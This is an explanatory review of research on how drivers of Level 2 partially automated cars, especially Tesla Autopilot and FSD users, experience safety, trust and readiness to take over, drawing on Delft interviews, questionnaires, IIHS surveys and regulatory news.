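# How drivers of partially automated cars experience safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to take over

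## What a partially automated car does and what it asks of the driver

A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver watches the road, corrects the car when it errs and remains responsible for the driving. Carmakers have sold such systems since the mid-2010s, at first mainly for motorways and more recently for city streets. Most of the time the driver does not work the controls, but must be able to take them back within seconds.

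*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study from Delft University of Technology, put 24 drivers on a two-way rural road in a car that steered itself and held 50 km/h. The vehicles ahead travelled at 40 km/h, so the car repeatedly pulled into the opposite lane to pass them and returned before oncoming traffic arrived. On every automated run, the researchers programmed the car to cut across the path of one motorcycle, as if the system had failed to detect it. The car gave no warning chime or message. The pedals did not work, so the driver had to notice the motorcycle and turn the wheel to avoid hitting it from the side.

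Researchers call such an error a silent failure. The automation gives no warning, so the driver can catch the error only by watching. In one respect the Delft drivers had an easier task than drivers on the road, because their instructions told them that the system might misdetect objects and cause a collision, and they experienced a failure eight times in a 90-minute session. An owner may drive for months between serious errors.

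### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together | Supervises at all times and stays responsible for the driving |
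| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions and calls the person when it cannot go on | May look away, but must take over when called |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits and stops safely without help | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Need not take over |

Partial automation is Level 2, and it differs from Level 3 in that the driver must watch the road. A Level 3 system has to detect that it is reaching its limits and give the driver time to respond, so the driver may read until a warning comes. A Level 2 system may give warnings, but the driver cannot count on one, so the absence of a warning does not mean the road ahead is clear.

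A higher level does not mean that the car can handle more kinds of road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), drives on city streets and highways, including through crowded neighbourhoods and construction zones. It is still Level 2, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* pointed out in August 2026, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 inside the areas that Waymo has mapped. A Level 3 system may work only on certain motorways.

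In 2018 guidance quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concedes that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to the average driver. Drivers therefore have to learn from something other than the car's behaviour, such as the manual, the dealer or the product's name, that only the Level 3 system allows them to read while it drives.

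The levels also help sort claims about safety. Mukherjee and colleagues observe that much of the evidence for a benefit comes from single features, such as automatic emergency braking, which cut rear-end crashes by about half. But emergency braking is Level 0. It briefly backs up a person who is driving, so its record does not show what happens when a person has to back up the automation.

### Sensing, engaging, overriding

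A basic Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car between the lane markings. Cameras detect markings, vehicles and signs. Many carmakers add radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly. Tesla relies on cameras, and the 2026 Model Y has nine, according to TechSpot. Software turns the sensor data into a path and a speed, and electric actuators carry them out. More advanced systems also follow a navigation route, change lanes and turn at junctions.

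The driver usually switches the system on with a lever, a button on the wheel or the touchscreen. Pressing the brake switches it off. Pressing the accelerator normally raises the speed for as long as the foot stays down, while the steering assistance carries on. The driver can take back the steering by turning the wheel against the system with a force above a set threshold. In one of the two steering modes in the Delft simulator, a torque of 0.2 newton metres was enough to cut the automation's share of the steering to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that value for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed. Carmakers choose their own thresholds. A driver can switch off the steering assistance by accident if the threshold is low, and has to turn the wheel against strong resistance in an emergency if it is high.

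Cars also differ in which functions stay on after the driver overrides the system. In some, turning the wheel switches off lane centring but leaves cruise control running. Researchers use the term "mode confusion" when a driver is wrong about which functions are active or which parts of the driving the car is doing.

Two kinds of attention check are common. The older one measures force on the steering wheel. If it detects no hands for a while, the car shows a visual warning, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or block further use of the automation. This check cannot detect where the driver is looking, so a person can satisfy it by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. The newer check uses a cabin camera to estimate from the driver's head and eyes whether they are facing the road. It tracks attention more closely, though a driver can look straight ahead and think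 about something else. Tesla has moved from wheel force to the camera, according to an owners' club president cited by TechSpot who has used the software since 2020.

Drivers may find it unclear whether they must keep their hands on the wheel. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) describes the European version of Tesla's system as "hands-off, eyes-on". But according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026), Italy's transport ministry tells drivers to keep both hands on the wheel at all times.

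### Trust, perceived safety, complacency and readiness

In this field, trust means willingness to rely on the system, and perceived safety means how safe the driver feels. They often rise and fall together, but a driver can feel safe in a car he does not trust because he keeps his hands on the wheel and expects to catch its mistakes. George and colleagues therefore asked for a separate rating of each, from 1 to 10, after every automated run.

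Perceived safety can also differ from the actual risk, which is hard to establish. Tesla claims, from its own comparison over 100 million km on public roads in the EU, that a crash is 4.1 times less likely with FSD (Supervised) than in manual driving (ecomento, 2026). Even if the figure is accurate, it describes the software together with a supervising driver, so it gives an owner no reason to supervise less.

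Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Drivers who trust a function too little switch it off when it would have helped, and those who trust it too much stop checking it when it needs checking. Experience doesn't reliably correct a driver's trust, because serious errors are rare. In a hypothetical example, a system misses one obstacle every 20,000 km on average, at random, and a driver covers 15,000 km a year with it. The chance of a year without a miss is about e^(−15,000/20,000), or 47%. Nearly half of such drivers would therefore see no misses that year, though their future risk would be the same as everyone else's.

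Complacency is the decline in monitoring that follows long experience with automation that works. George and colleagues link it to underload, in which a person who moves from steering to watching has too little to do, becomes less vigilant and reacts more slowly. Drivers can become complacent without deciding to take a risk, and may sincerely report paying attention while looking at the road less than before.

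In a takeover, the driver resumes control of steering or speed, either because the car prompts them to or because they decide to. Takeover readiness is the driver's ability, at a given moment, to notice a problem and correct it in time. It depends on where the driver is looking, whether they are paying attention, where their hands and feet are, and whether they understand what the car is about to do. A driver who assumes that the car has detected a stopped lorry is not ready, even with both hands on the wheel.

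### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months monitoring is less practised than one who ran the process by hand. Yet the operator has to step in when something unusual has happened and the work demands more skill than normal. People also cannot watch well for long when almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research that put the limit at about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

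Mukherjee and colleagues apply the idea to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must stay attentive to technology that they cannot fully control. Supervising a car is in some ways harder than supervising a plant, because plant operators have professional training and often have minutes to diagnose a fault, whereas a driver may have a few seconds and has usually had no training in supervision. But most drivers still do some of their driving by hand, which helps maintain their skill, though the amount of practice depends on how often they use the automation. One Uber driver in San Francisco, described by TechSpot, estimates that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time, which would leave him about three minutes of unaided steering in every hour of driving.

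### A time budget

The seconds available to a supervising driver convert directly into metres:

distance covered = speed × (time looking away + time to recognise + time to act)

At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres per second. Suppose the driver glances at the centre screen for 1.5 seconds, needs 1 second to recognise that the car is not slowing for a stationary vehicle, and takes 0.5 seconds to get a foot onto the brake. The car covers about 92 metres in those three seconds, and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 67 metres. If the stationary vehicle was 150 metres away when the glance began, the car hits it at nearly 40 km/h. Without the glance, the same driver stops about 37 metres short of it.

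A car approaches a slower vehicle ahead at the difference between their speeds, so a car travelling at 110 km/h gains only 25 metres in three seconds on one travelling at 80 km/h.

Recognition may well take longer under automation than in ordinary driving, because a supervising driver has to judge whether the car will respond to an obstacle as well as see it. The natural way to find out is to wait until the point where the car usually brakes. If it doesn't brake then, much of the time available to react has already passed.

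### How widely drivers use these systems

Level 2 equipment is common in new cars, though estimates vary. Mukherjee and colleagues cite one series for the United States in which the share of new cars with Level 2 rises from 2.9% in 2019 to about 46.5% by mid-2022, and another in which it is above 70% in 2020 and 85% in 2022. Both series end in 2022 and count cars equipped with Level 2, whether or not their owners use it.

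Tesla publishes more than most carmakers about its own system. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 0.85 million active FSD subscriptions for the first quarter of 2025 and 1.28 million a year later. ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the third quarter of 2026 as 1.74 million, which includes one-off purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials. More than 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription. These figures measure paying customers, not how far anyone drove with the system on. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that the driver must actively supervise and that the system does not make the vehicle autonomous.

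In North America, General Motors sells Super Cruise and Ford sells BlueCruise. Both let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks their eyes. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz won German approval for a supervised system that drives from point to point and for a hands-free motorway function that works at up to 130 km/h. Dagens PS's *Rattlöst i Rom* reports that the system is already available in China and that Mercedes plans to launch it in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027.

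Chinese companies including Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto offer supervised driving through city traffic. BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, announced in February 2025 that it would put its God's Eye driver assistance into nearly all its models, including cheap small cars. In October 2026, Tesla was still working with Chinese authorities on the approvals it needed to offer FSD (Supervised) more widely there.

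In Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, and other countries then recognised that approval one by one. According to Tesla's third-quarter report, as summarised for Tencent News by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华"*, the system had reached nine EU countries, more than 100,000 users and over 160 million km. On 20 November Italy became the twelfth country to approve it, after the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, Czechia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland. By then Tesla had renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla Assisted Driving*, which cites the trade site Electrek.

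The EU-wide vote on Tesla's driver-assistance software that many had expected in October 2026 did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported beforehand that the agenda for the 6 October meeting of the member states' committee allowed 25 minutes for further discussion and no vote. Germany's transport minister supported quick approval across the EU, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026), but Germany had not approved the system for its own roads when Italy did. The committee's next meeting was then postponed from 1 to 15 December, a Commission spokesperson told Reuters (*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, CNA). As of 1 December, a vote was only possible at that meeting, not certain, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC,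 2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals already in force, ecomento reports, citing Reuters.

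## What owners say about safety and trust: interviews and surveys

Much of the published evidence on how owners feel about partial automation comes from one set of interviews. Between February and June 2022, Sina Nordhoff and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom, for 78 minutes on average. The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone answered the same questions but could talk freely. Participants saw the questions on their own screens and answered the personal ones, on age, education and frequency of use, after the interviewer had left the call.

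These experienced users had driven for an average of 27 months with Autopilot, Tesla's older system for highways, and eight months with FSD Beta, the early test version of its city-street system. About 82% had both systems and the rest had only Autopilot.

Several papers draw on the same interviews. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) used them to study misuse. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) examined why the driver or the car switches the system off. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) analysed trust and perceived safety. Because the papers share one sample, agreement between them does not count as replication.

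The sample was very unrepresentative of drivers in general. The researchers recruited through interest groups on Reddit, Facebook, Discord and Twitter, and asked participants to suggest others. As a result, 91% were men, 30% were engineers, 60% had at least a bachelor's degree and one in five lived in California. People who had sold the car or given up on the software were less likely to be reading those forums. The interviews ended before Tesla opened FSD Beta to all its North American buyers in November 2022. Participants had joined a limited early-access programme, and Tesla had warned them by email beforehand that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

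Self-report has limits that a better sample would not remove. Drivers cannot report hazards they never noticed, and few know how long they look away from the road. Owners may also play down problems with a product they like, or describe themselves as more careful than they are. The interviews are good evidence of what drivers notice and how they explain it to themselves, but not of how often anything happens.

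### Trust in two systems in the same car

In the Delft interviews, 93% of participants said they trusted Autopilot and none said they distrusted it, while 42% said they trusted FSD Beta and 36% said they distrusted it. Drivers were judging what each system could do on the roads where they used it. Most participants had both systems in the same car, so loyalty to Tesla or a trusting personality cannot explain much of the gap.

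Most also knew that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous (79%) and that it was a hands-on feature (90%). Only 22% thought FSD Beta was safer than a human driver, but 75% agreed that there were no safety issues with Autopilot. Some of them may have meant only that it worked as designed, since one driver explained that it did exactly what it was supposed to do.

### What raises and lowers trust

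Nordhoff and Hagenzieker read the transcripts for themes and kept those raised by at least five participants. This gave 29 factors, of which 12 concerned the driver, 10 the automation and 7 the surroundings. The surroundings included training and advertising as well as the road. A program then searched the transcripts for words belonging to each factor and counted how often they appeared within ten words of a word for trust or perceived safety.

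| Factor | Hits with trust | Hits with perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's understanding of what the system can do | 180 | 381 |
| Software updates | 172 | 282 |
| Safety benefits, such as avoided crashes | 120 | 464 |
| Experience with the system | 97 | 267 |
| Explanations of why the car acted as it did | 86 | 312 |
| How confidently the car drives | 73 | 107 |
| Reliability | 57 | 107 |
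| Predictability | 34 | 114 |
| Distance to other road users | 29 | 121 |

These figures count word combinations rather than drivers, so one talkative participant could supply many of them. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that the factors relate more strongly to perceived safety than to trust, but their method made that result more likely. Their published word lists contain 34 terms for feeling safe or unsafe and five for trust, and the interview had seven questions about perceived safety and four about trust. The program classed only 69 of the 1,196 trust hits as low trust, although more than a third of participants distrusted FSD Beta, so it probably missed many statements of distrust. The researchers also did not check whether a second person would code the transcripts the same way.

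In their explanations, many drivers tied trust to predictability. They felt safe when the car did what they expected and uneasy when they could not tell what it would do next. In the word count, predictability appeared more often with terms for feeling unsafe (68 hits) than with terms for feeling safe (46), perhaps because people notice it mainly when it is missing.

Hesitation lowered trust too, so cautious driving does not always reassure the driver. In uncertain situations, FSD Beta would slow, move off and stop again, and one driver worried that this would cause a collision with the traffic behind. Following distance also mattered. One owner found his first drives with Autopilot frightening because the gap to the car ahead was at its shortest setting and nobody had told him he could change it. He was happy with the system once he had lengthened the gap.

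Updates could raise or lower drivers' trust. Some drivers gained confidence with each version, and one applauded when the car managed an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal). Another participant complained that whenever Tesla introduced something new, something else broke. Even if a driver has carefully learned the system's weak points, an update can make that knowledge out of date overnight.

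Drivers also disagreed about the screen that shows what the car has detected. Some felt safer because they could compare the car's view with their own, while others found it distracting. The screen shows objects but little about why the car acts as it does. One participant compared the system to a black box because he could not tell why it made certain decisions.

How safe participants felt also depended on their own confidence and abilities. Those who described themselves as nervous drivers tended to feel less safe with the automation on. Older drivers and those with poor eyesight or slower reflexes often felt safer with it on, because they were comparing it with their own declining abilities. Several participants credited the car with preventing a crash, for instance by moving away from a vehicle that had drifted into their lane from the blind spot. These accounts are sincere, but nobody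 can tell from them whether there would have been a crash without the automation.

Drivers said that trusting the system led them to switch it on more often and supervise it less closely, for example by keeping their feet further from the pedals. The driver whose words gave the paper its title admitted to over-trusting Autopilot and using it "too liberally". According to Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, even participants who could correctly explain that the system needed constant supervision failed to supervise it.

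They used these accounts to build a model, which they have not tested. In this model, the steps follow a fixed order: the driver judges that the car is capable, expects it to complete the manoeuvre safely, comes to trust it, and feels safe as a result. Trust and the feeling of safety then shape how the driver uses the car, and each drive influences the driver's next judgement of what the car can do.

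### What drivers call hazardous

Phantom braking, in which the car brakes, sometimes hard, with no real obstacle ahead, is among the best-documented complaints. Electrek, a trade site, reported in November 2021 that many more Tesla owners were describing dangerous cases on Autopilot. The following year, the US safety regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for information about more than 750 owner complaints, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The problem was widespread enough to investigate, but the number of complaints is not a rate, because nobody knows how many kilometres the cars had driven or how many owners never complained. The Delft interviews took place in the same months, with people from online Tesla groups, so the publicity may have made phantom braking come to mind more easily for them.

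When a car brakes for no reason, the danger is mostly of being hit from behind. If a car travelling at 110 km/h brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the driver takes two seconds to press the accelerator, the car loses 22 km/h. A vehicle that was following one second behind, and whose driver has not yet reacted, is then about 25 metres away instead of 31 and closing at 6 metres per second. Its driver has about four seconds left before a collision, or about one and a half if the vehicle was following only half a second behind. Most cases would therefore frighten people without causing a crash, but the outcome depends largely on the driver behind, whom the supervising driver does not control.

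Drivers in the Delft interviews also complained that the car did not detect debris on the road. Debris is hard for a camera system to detect because it is often small and low and can have almost any shape. Drivers also objected when the car passed too close to parked vehicles. A person would move over in case a door opened, but a system that keeps the car in the centre of the lane may leave less room than the driver wants. Lorries in the next lane caused similar discomfort.

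Low sun and rain make matters worse by degrading the camera image, and rain also limits what the driver can see. One participant described driving with the system in the rain as a rush of adrenaline and anxiety. In Nordhoff's analysis of the same interviews, drivers' reasons for switching the automation off included weather, road layout and road condition.

Junctions combine several of these difficulties. The car has to judge the speed of crossing traffic, choose a gap and move into it, and a driver who doubts its choice has little time to decide whether to intervene. One participant trusted FSD Beta in many situations but would not have wanted to try it in San Francisco. Drivers most readily said they felt safe on a motorway in light traffic.

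### Why a false alarm and a missed obstacle damage trust differently

Engineers can reduce phantom braking, a false alarm often set off by shadows or bridges, by making the software wait for stronger evidence before it brakes. This makes the ride smoother, but the car then misses more real obstacles, such as debris. Braking on weaker evidence has the opposite effect.

Drivers experience phantom braking far more often than missed obstacles. Take a hypothetical system that brakes for nothing once every 2,000 km, meets a real obstacle once every 10,000 km, and fails to detect one obstacle in ten. An owner who drives 15,000 km a year will experience seven or eight phantom brakings a year and one missed obstacle in almost seven years. Although the missed obstacle could kill him, he will talk about phantom braking when researchers ask what worries him.

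Drivers can also recognize a false alarm more easily than a miss, which is often ambiguous. When the car brakes on an empty road, the driver knows at once that the system was wrong. But if he brakes early for a stopped vehicle, he never finds out whether the car would have braked, and he may conclude that it was about to.

False alarms and misses affect different parts of trust. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance (accepting what a system does when it acts) from reliance (assuming that all is well when it does nothing). False alarms mainly weaken compliance. A driver who has had several may keep a foot over the accelerator and cancel the next braking as soon as it starts, even if it is necessary. Misses weaken reliance. A driver who has seen one is likely to watch the road more closely, as a Level 2 system requires, but few drivers see one. If an update removes most of the phantom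 braking but doesn't reduce misses, owners will probably trust the whole system more, including when it does nothing.

### Larger samples

In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) asked many more drivers similar questions, including owners of other makes. Between November 2020 and January 2021 they collected 1,557 online questionnaires and kept 1,137. They advertised the survey at Tesla charging stations near Utrecht, Dordrecht and Amsterdam, in owners' clubs and forums, on Reddit, Facebook and LinkedIn, and among Toyota Motor Europe staff. The paper gives no breakdown by country, but according to a later paper from the same survey, the researchers mainly used American forums. Among respondents who named their car, 35% drove a Tesla and 25% a Toyota. Four in five were men.

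Only drivers whose cars had suitable equipment were asked about trust and safety, so each of the main results is based on about 610 to 650 answers. Of these drivers, 87% agreed that they felt safe most of the time and 82% that they felt relaxed, while 8% felt anxious most of the time. Most (89%) trusted the car to control its speed and distance, but fewer (72%) trusted it to stay centred in the lane.

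In other answers, about 21% said they were concerned about their general safety most of the time, about 27% sometimes felt hesitant about switching the system on, and 41% were sometimes unwilling to hand over control. Some of the 92% who did not report anxiety therefore still had reservations.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, surveyed 604 American drivers between January and November 2021 for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024). It recruited them through vehicle records and commercial survey panels instead of enthusiast forums, and accepted only regular users of the automation. About a third drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a third a Nissan or Infiniti with ProPILOT Assist, and a third a Tesla with Autopilot. ProPILOT Assist and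 Autopilot require hands on the wheel, but Super Cruise does not.

| Answer | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Had to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 23% | 48% |
| Safe to look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| Safe to look away for more than a few seconds, system off | 9% | 5% | 4% |
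| Safe to text, system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Safe to text, system off | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The first row is the survey's best-known result, and is more worrying than the Delft participants' answers about what kind of system they had. A driver can know that a car is not autonomous and still feel comfortable without watching the road. Most of the comfortable drivers had easy conditions in mind. Free-flowing motorway traffic was the situation named by 95% of those with Super Cruise, 79% with ProPILOT Assist and 75% with Autopilot.

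Nearly half of the Autopilot users had needed to intervene suddenly, about twice the share in the other groups. But Autopilot users had generally owned their cars for longer and drove them more often, and they could use their system on more kinds of road than Super Cruise users could. This gave them more chances to meet a surprise, so the difference does not show that Autopilot failed twice as often per kilometre. Comfort was still common among Autopilot users, so unexpected behaviour had not made the group generally wary.

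The differences between makes have several possible causes. The IIHS statement on the survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), cites advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers clap along to a song, and the name Autopilot, which suggests more than the system can do. The customers also differed. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were mostly men, with Super Cruise users older and Autopilot users younger. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of a system's design from the effect of who bought it.

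About half of each group said they felt extremely safe knowing that the car would alert an inattentive driver. Only around one in five of those who had received a warning found it at least somewhat annoying. Some of the comfort that owners report may therefore come from believing that the car will alert them if their attention lapses.

Later research shows that drivers can be confident about their car's automation and still misunderstand it. In the 2021 questionnaire, 89% of respondents agreed that they always knew when their car was in partially automated mode. IIHS researchers later tested a related kind of knowledge instead of asking drivers to rate it. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked regular users what happens when the driver steers while the automation is on. After watching a video of such a manoeuvre, respondents tended to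 think that their own system would stay on and keep helping, even if it was one that would not (IIHS, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). This is mode confusion, which drivers cannot report because they are unaware of it. Salehi et al. (2025) found that most of their participants formed a broadly accurate early picture of Autopilot but understood its limits in city driving less well.

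### How trust relates to use

In a second paper from the 2020–21 questionnaire, *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) examined which attitudes go with heavier use. They kept the 628 original respondents who had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a car no more than four years old and used them at least monthly. The paper refines the earlier analysis but is not an independent check on it.

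The researchers used structural equation modelling. They combined several answers into one score for each attitude. The score for "perceived safety", for example, combines answers about feeling safe, relaxed and not anxious. They then specified which attitudes might influence which others, and estimated the strength of each link while holding the other influences constant. A coefficient of 0.4 means that a driver who scores one standard deviation higher on the first attitude scores, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second.

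| Path in the main model | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust → frequency of use | 0.435 | Yes |
| Trust → secondary tasks | 0.309 | Yes |
| Trust → perceived benefits | 0.729 | Yes |
| Perceived safety → frequency of use | 0.020 | No |
| Perceived safety → secondary tasks | −0.015 | No |
| Perceived benefits → frequency of use | 0.065 | No |

Secondary tasks are activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Taken separately, trust and perceived safety have almost the same correlation with use, 0.36 and 0.34. When both are in one model, only trust appears to matter for behaviour. But the two attitudes overlap heavily, and in such a model the stronger measure can account for nearly all of what they share. The result shows that perceived safety adds little once trust is known, though it may still influence behaviour.

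The link between trust and secondary tasks is also uncertain. After the researchers added personality, driving history and the car's performance to the model, the paper's table lists the path from trust to secondary tasks twice, as 0.309 and as −0.044. The enlarged model explains only about 1% of the variation in secondary tasks, which fits the second figure better. Its overall fit also fell below the researchers' own standard. The model is therefore weak evidence that drivers who trust the car do more things besides driving, though the idea is plausible and agrees with the interviews.

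The enlarged model's results do match the interviews on what trust depends on. Drivers trusted the car more if it detected lane markings well (0.383) and accelerated and braked smoothly (0.325). Temperamentally nervous drivers felt less safe (−0.412). Smoothness, which a passenger would also notice, is not the same as competence in an emergency.

The survey also cannot show whether perceived safety leads to trust or trust leads to perceived safety. In the 2021 paper, the researchers modelled perceived safety as influencing trust and obtained a coefficient of 0.69. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker modelled the influence in the opposite direction. Answers collected at a single moment are compatible with either order, and many respondents may not distinguish between the two attitudes.

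### How comfort and danger can both be true

Drivers expressed more concern in the interviews than in the questionnaires, but some of this difference disappears when the product is the same. In the interviews, 93% trusted Autopilot, close to the 89% of questionnaire respondents who trusted their cars to keep speed and distance. The interviewees distrusted FSD Beta, which drove in cities. Very few questionnaire respondents can have used it, because Tesla had only begun testing it with a small group of customers in October 2020.

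The questions also differed. Questionnaire respondents reported how they felt "most of the time", while the Delft interviewers asked people to recall the situations in which they typically felt unsafe. A driver who uses the system for 20 hours a month and has one ten-second scare can truthfully agree that he feels safe most of the time, and still describe the scare at length in an interview.

In the 2021 questionnaire, 87% of respondents felt safe most of the time and 41% were sometimes unwilling to hand over control, so at least about a quarter must have reported both.

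Drivers also choose when to use the automation, and in the 2023 analysis 76% said they switched it off when they did not trust it. Their ratings therefore describe the roads and situations in which they were willing to leave it on. Drivers who disliked the system altogether are mostly absent. The IIHS researchers turned away 256 people who had it but never or almost never used it.

Finally, many owners feel safe because they believe they can intervene when needed. "I feel safe because I can take over at any time", one Delft participant said. Owners who think this way may still feel safe after the car makes many mistakes, but the feeling is justified only if they can in fact take over in time.

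## What owners say about their readiness to take over

In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked the 103 Tesla drivers in the Delft interviews separate questions about their eyes, attention, hands and feet, and about whether they stayed prepared to correct the car. Drivers who had both Autopilot and FSD Beta answered each question for both systems.

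The researchers sorted the answers into 15 themes and counted how many participants mentioned each one. All the participants had Autopilot and about 84 had FSD Beta. A dash in the table means the paper reports no mentions.

| What participants described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental and physical work than manual driving | 73 | – |
| More work | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
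| More stress | – | 19 |
| Noticing more of what happens around the car | 47 | – |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Mind wandering, or falling asleep | 15 | – |
| Driving with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Hands off the wheel for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Being better prepared to take over | – | 31 |
| Losing skill or ease in manual driving | 19 | – |

Only one person did the sorting, and a low count may mean that few people mentioned the subject. The counts are more useful for comparing the two systems than for estimating how many owners behave in a given way.

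### Eyes and attention

With Autopilot on, one participant answered work emails, looking away for 15 to 20 seconds at a time. At 110 km/h a car covers 460 to 610 metres in that time. Another claimed to have driven 44 miles (71 km) of freeway without looking up. A third worked on a laptop while driving on a country road until the car entered a small town, where the speed limit dropped by 25 mph and a police officer pulled the driver over.

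Some of these habits began before the drivers used automation. The driver who answered emails had previously read an entire newspaper on a phone while driving an ordinary Honda. To know what Autopilot changed, researchers would have to compare how each driver behaves with Autopilot and in manual control.

Many participants said Autopilot made them more aware because they no longer had to concentrate on keeping the car in its lane. One passed the time counting how many other drivers were using their phones, and estimated about one in ten. But spare attention helps only if the driver directs some of it to the road ahead and to what the car is about to do. The same participant had hit debris soon after getting Autopilot, and said the fright was a reminder that they were not a passenger. Another was deep in conversation when a large block of styrofoam appeared in the lane. The car did not detect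 it and ran it over.

Participants also described losing track of the drive. On a long highway trip, one driver saw the car signal and move towards an exit, assumed it had made a mistake and switched off the automation. The map then showed it was the right exit. Others had briefly fallen asleep, one after 17 or 18 hours of driving. Another nodded off with both hands still on the wheel, so the car did not detect it.

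Participants said they hardly dared to look away when using FSD Beta. One driver rated his attention at 200% of normal with FSD Beta and 80% with Autopilot.

### Hands and feet

Nordhoff and colleagues showed participants pictures of hand positions and asked which ones they typically used. With Autopilot, the most common choice was the bottom of the wheel (48%). With FSD Beta, it was one hand on each side (42%), and 32% chose the bottom.

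Some drivers kept only one hand on the wheel because of the car's attention check, which measures force on the wheel. Two hands can apply enough force to switch off the automated steering by accident, so these drivers rested one hand lightly. In the same interviews, one participant told Nordhoff and De Winter about hovering a hand above the wheel in bends to avoid switching the steering off. Another had responded to a prompt by nudging the wheel too hard, which switched Autopilot off halfway round a bend. Some participants had bypassed the check. One driver said he would rather share the road with someone who was watching it with their hands off the wheel than with someone who kept a hand on the wheel and read email.

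Drivers also positioned their feet differently with the two systems. With Autopilot, they put them flat on the floor or pulled them back towards the seat, and one sometimes sat cross-legged with his shoes off on long night drives. With FSD Beta, drivers kept the right foot raised, but several held it over the accelerator because they expected phantom braking, the error they met most often. If the car fails to brake for a real obstacle, these drivers still have to move their foot to the brake.

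### Least ready with the system they trusted most

Most of these differences come from how much participants expected each system to fail. One driver said they could act at any moment with either system, but with FSD Beta they sat tense, gripping the wheel and holding a foot over whichever pedal seemed likely to be needed. Another admitted to not always being prepared to take over with Autopilot, and said this was a large part of its appeal.

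Drivers using FSD Beta had many reasons to stay ready to take over. One participant counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip to work, or about one every 400 metres. Others compared using the system to babysitting or sitting beside a learner driver. Supervising it was tiring, so some drivers took breaks from using it.

As a result, participants were least ready to take over with the system they found safest. Tiredness made this worse. Some drivers switched FSD Beta off when they were tired because they could not supervise it properly. But 22 participants described relying on Autopilot too much, some of them when they were tired or distracted, and one after drinking too much. One used it at night in case they fell asleep for a second or two.

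Autopilot was also a reason for 44 participants to travel further by car. One had driven for 18 to 20 hours and said he arrived wide awake. Supervising it for long hours may cancel some of the benefit of easier driving.

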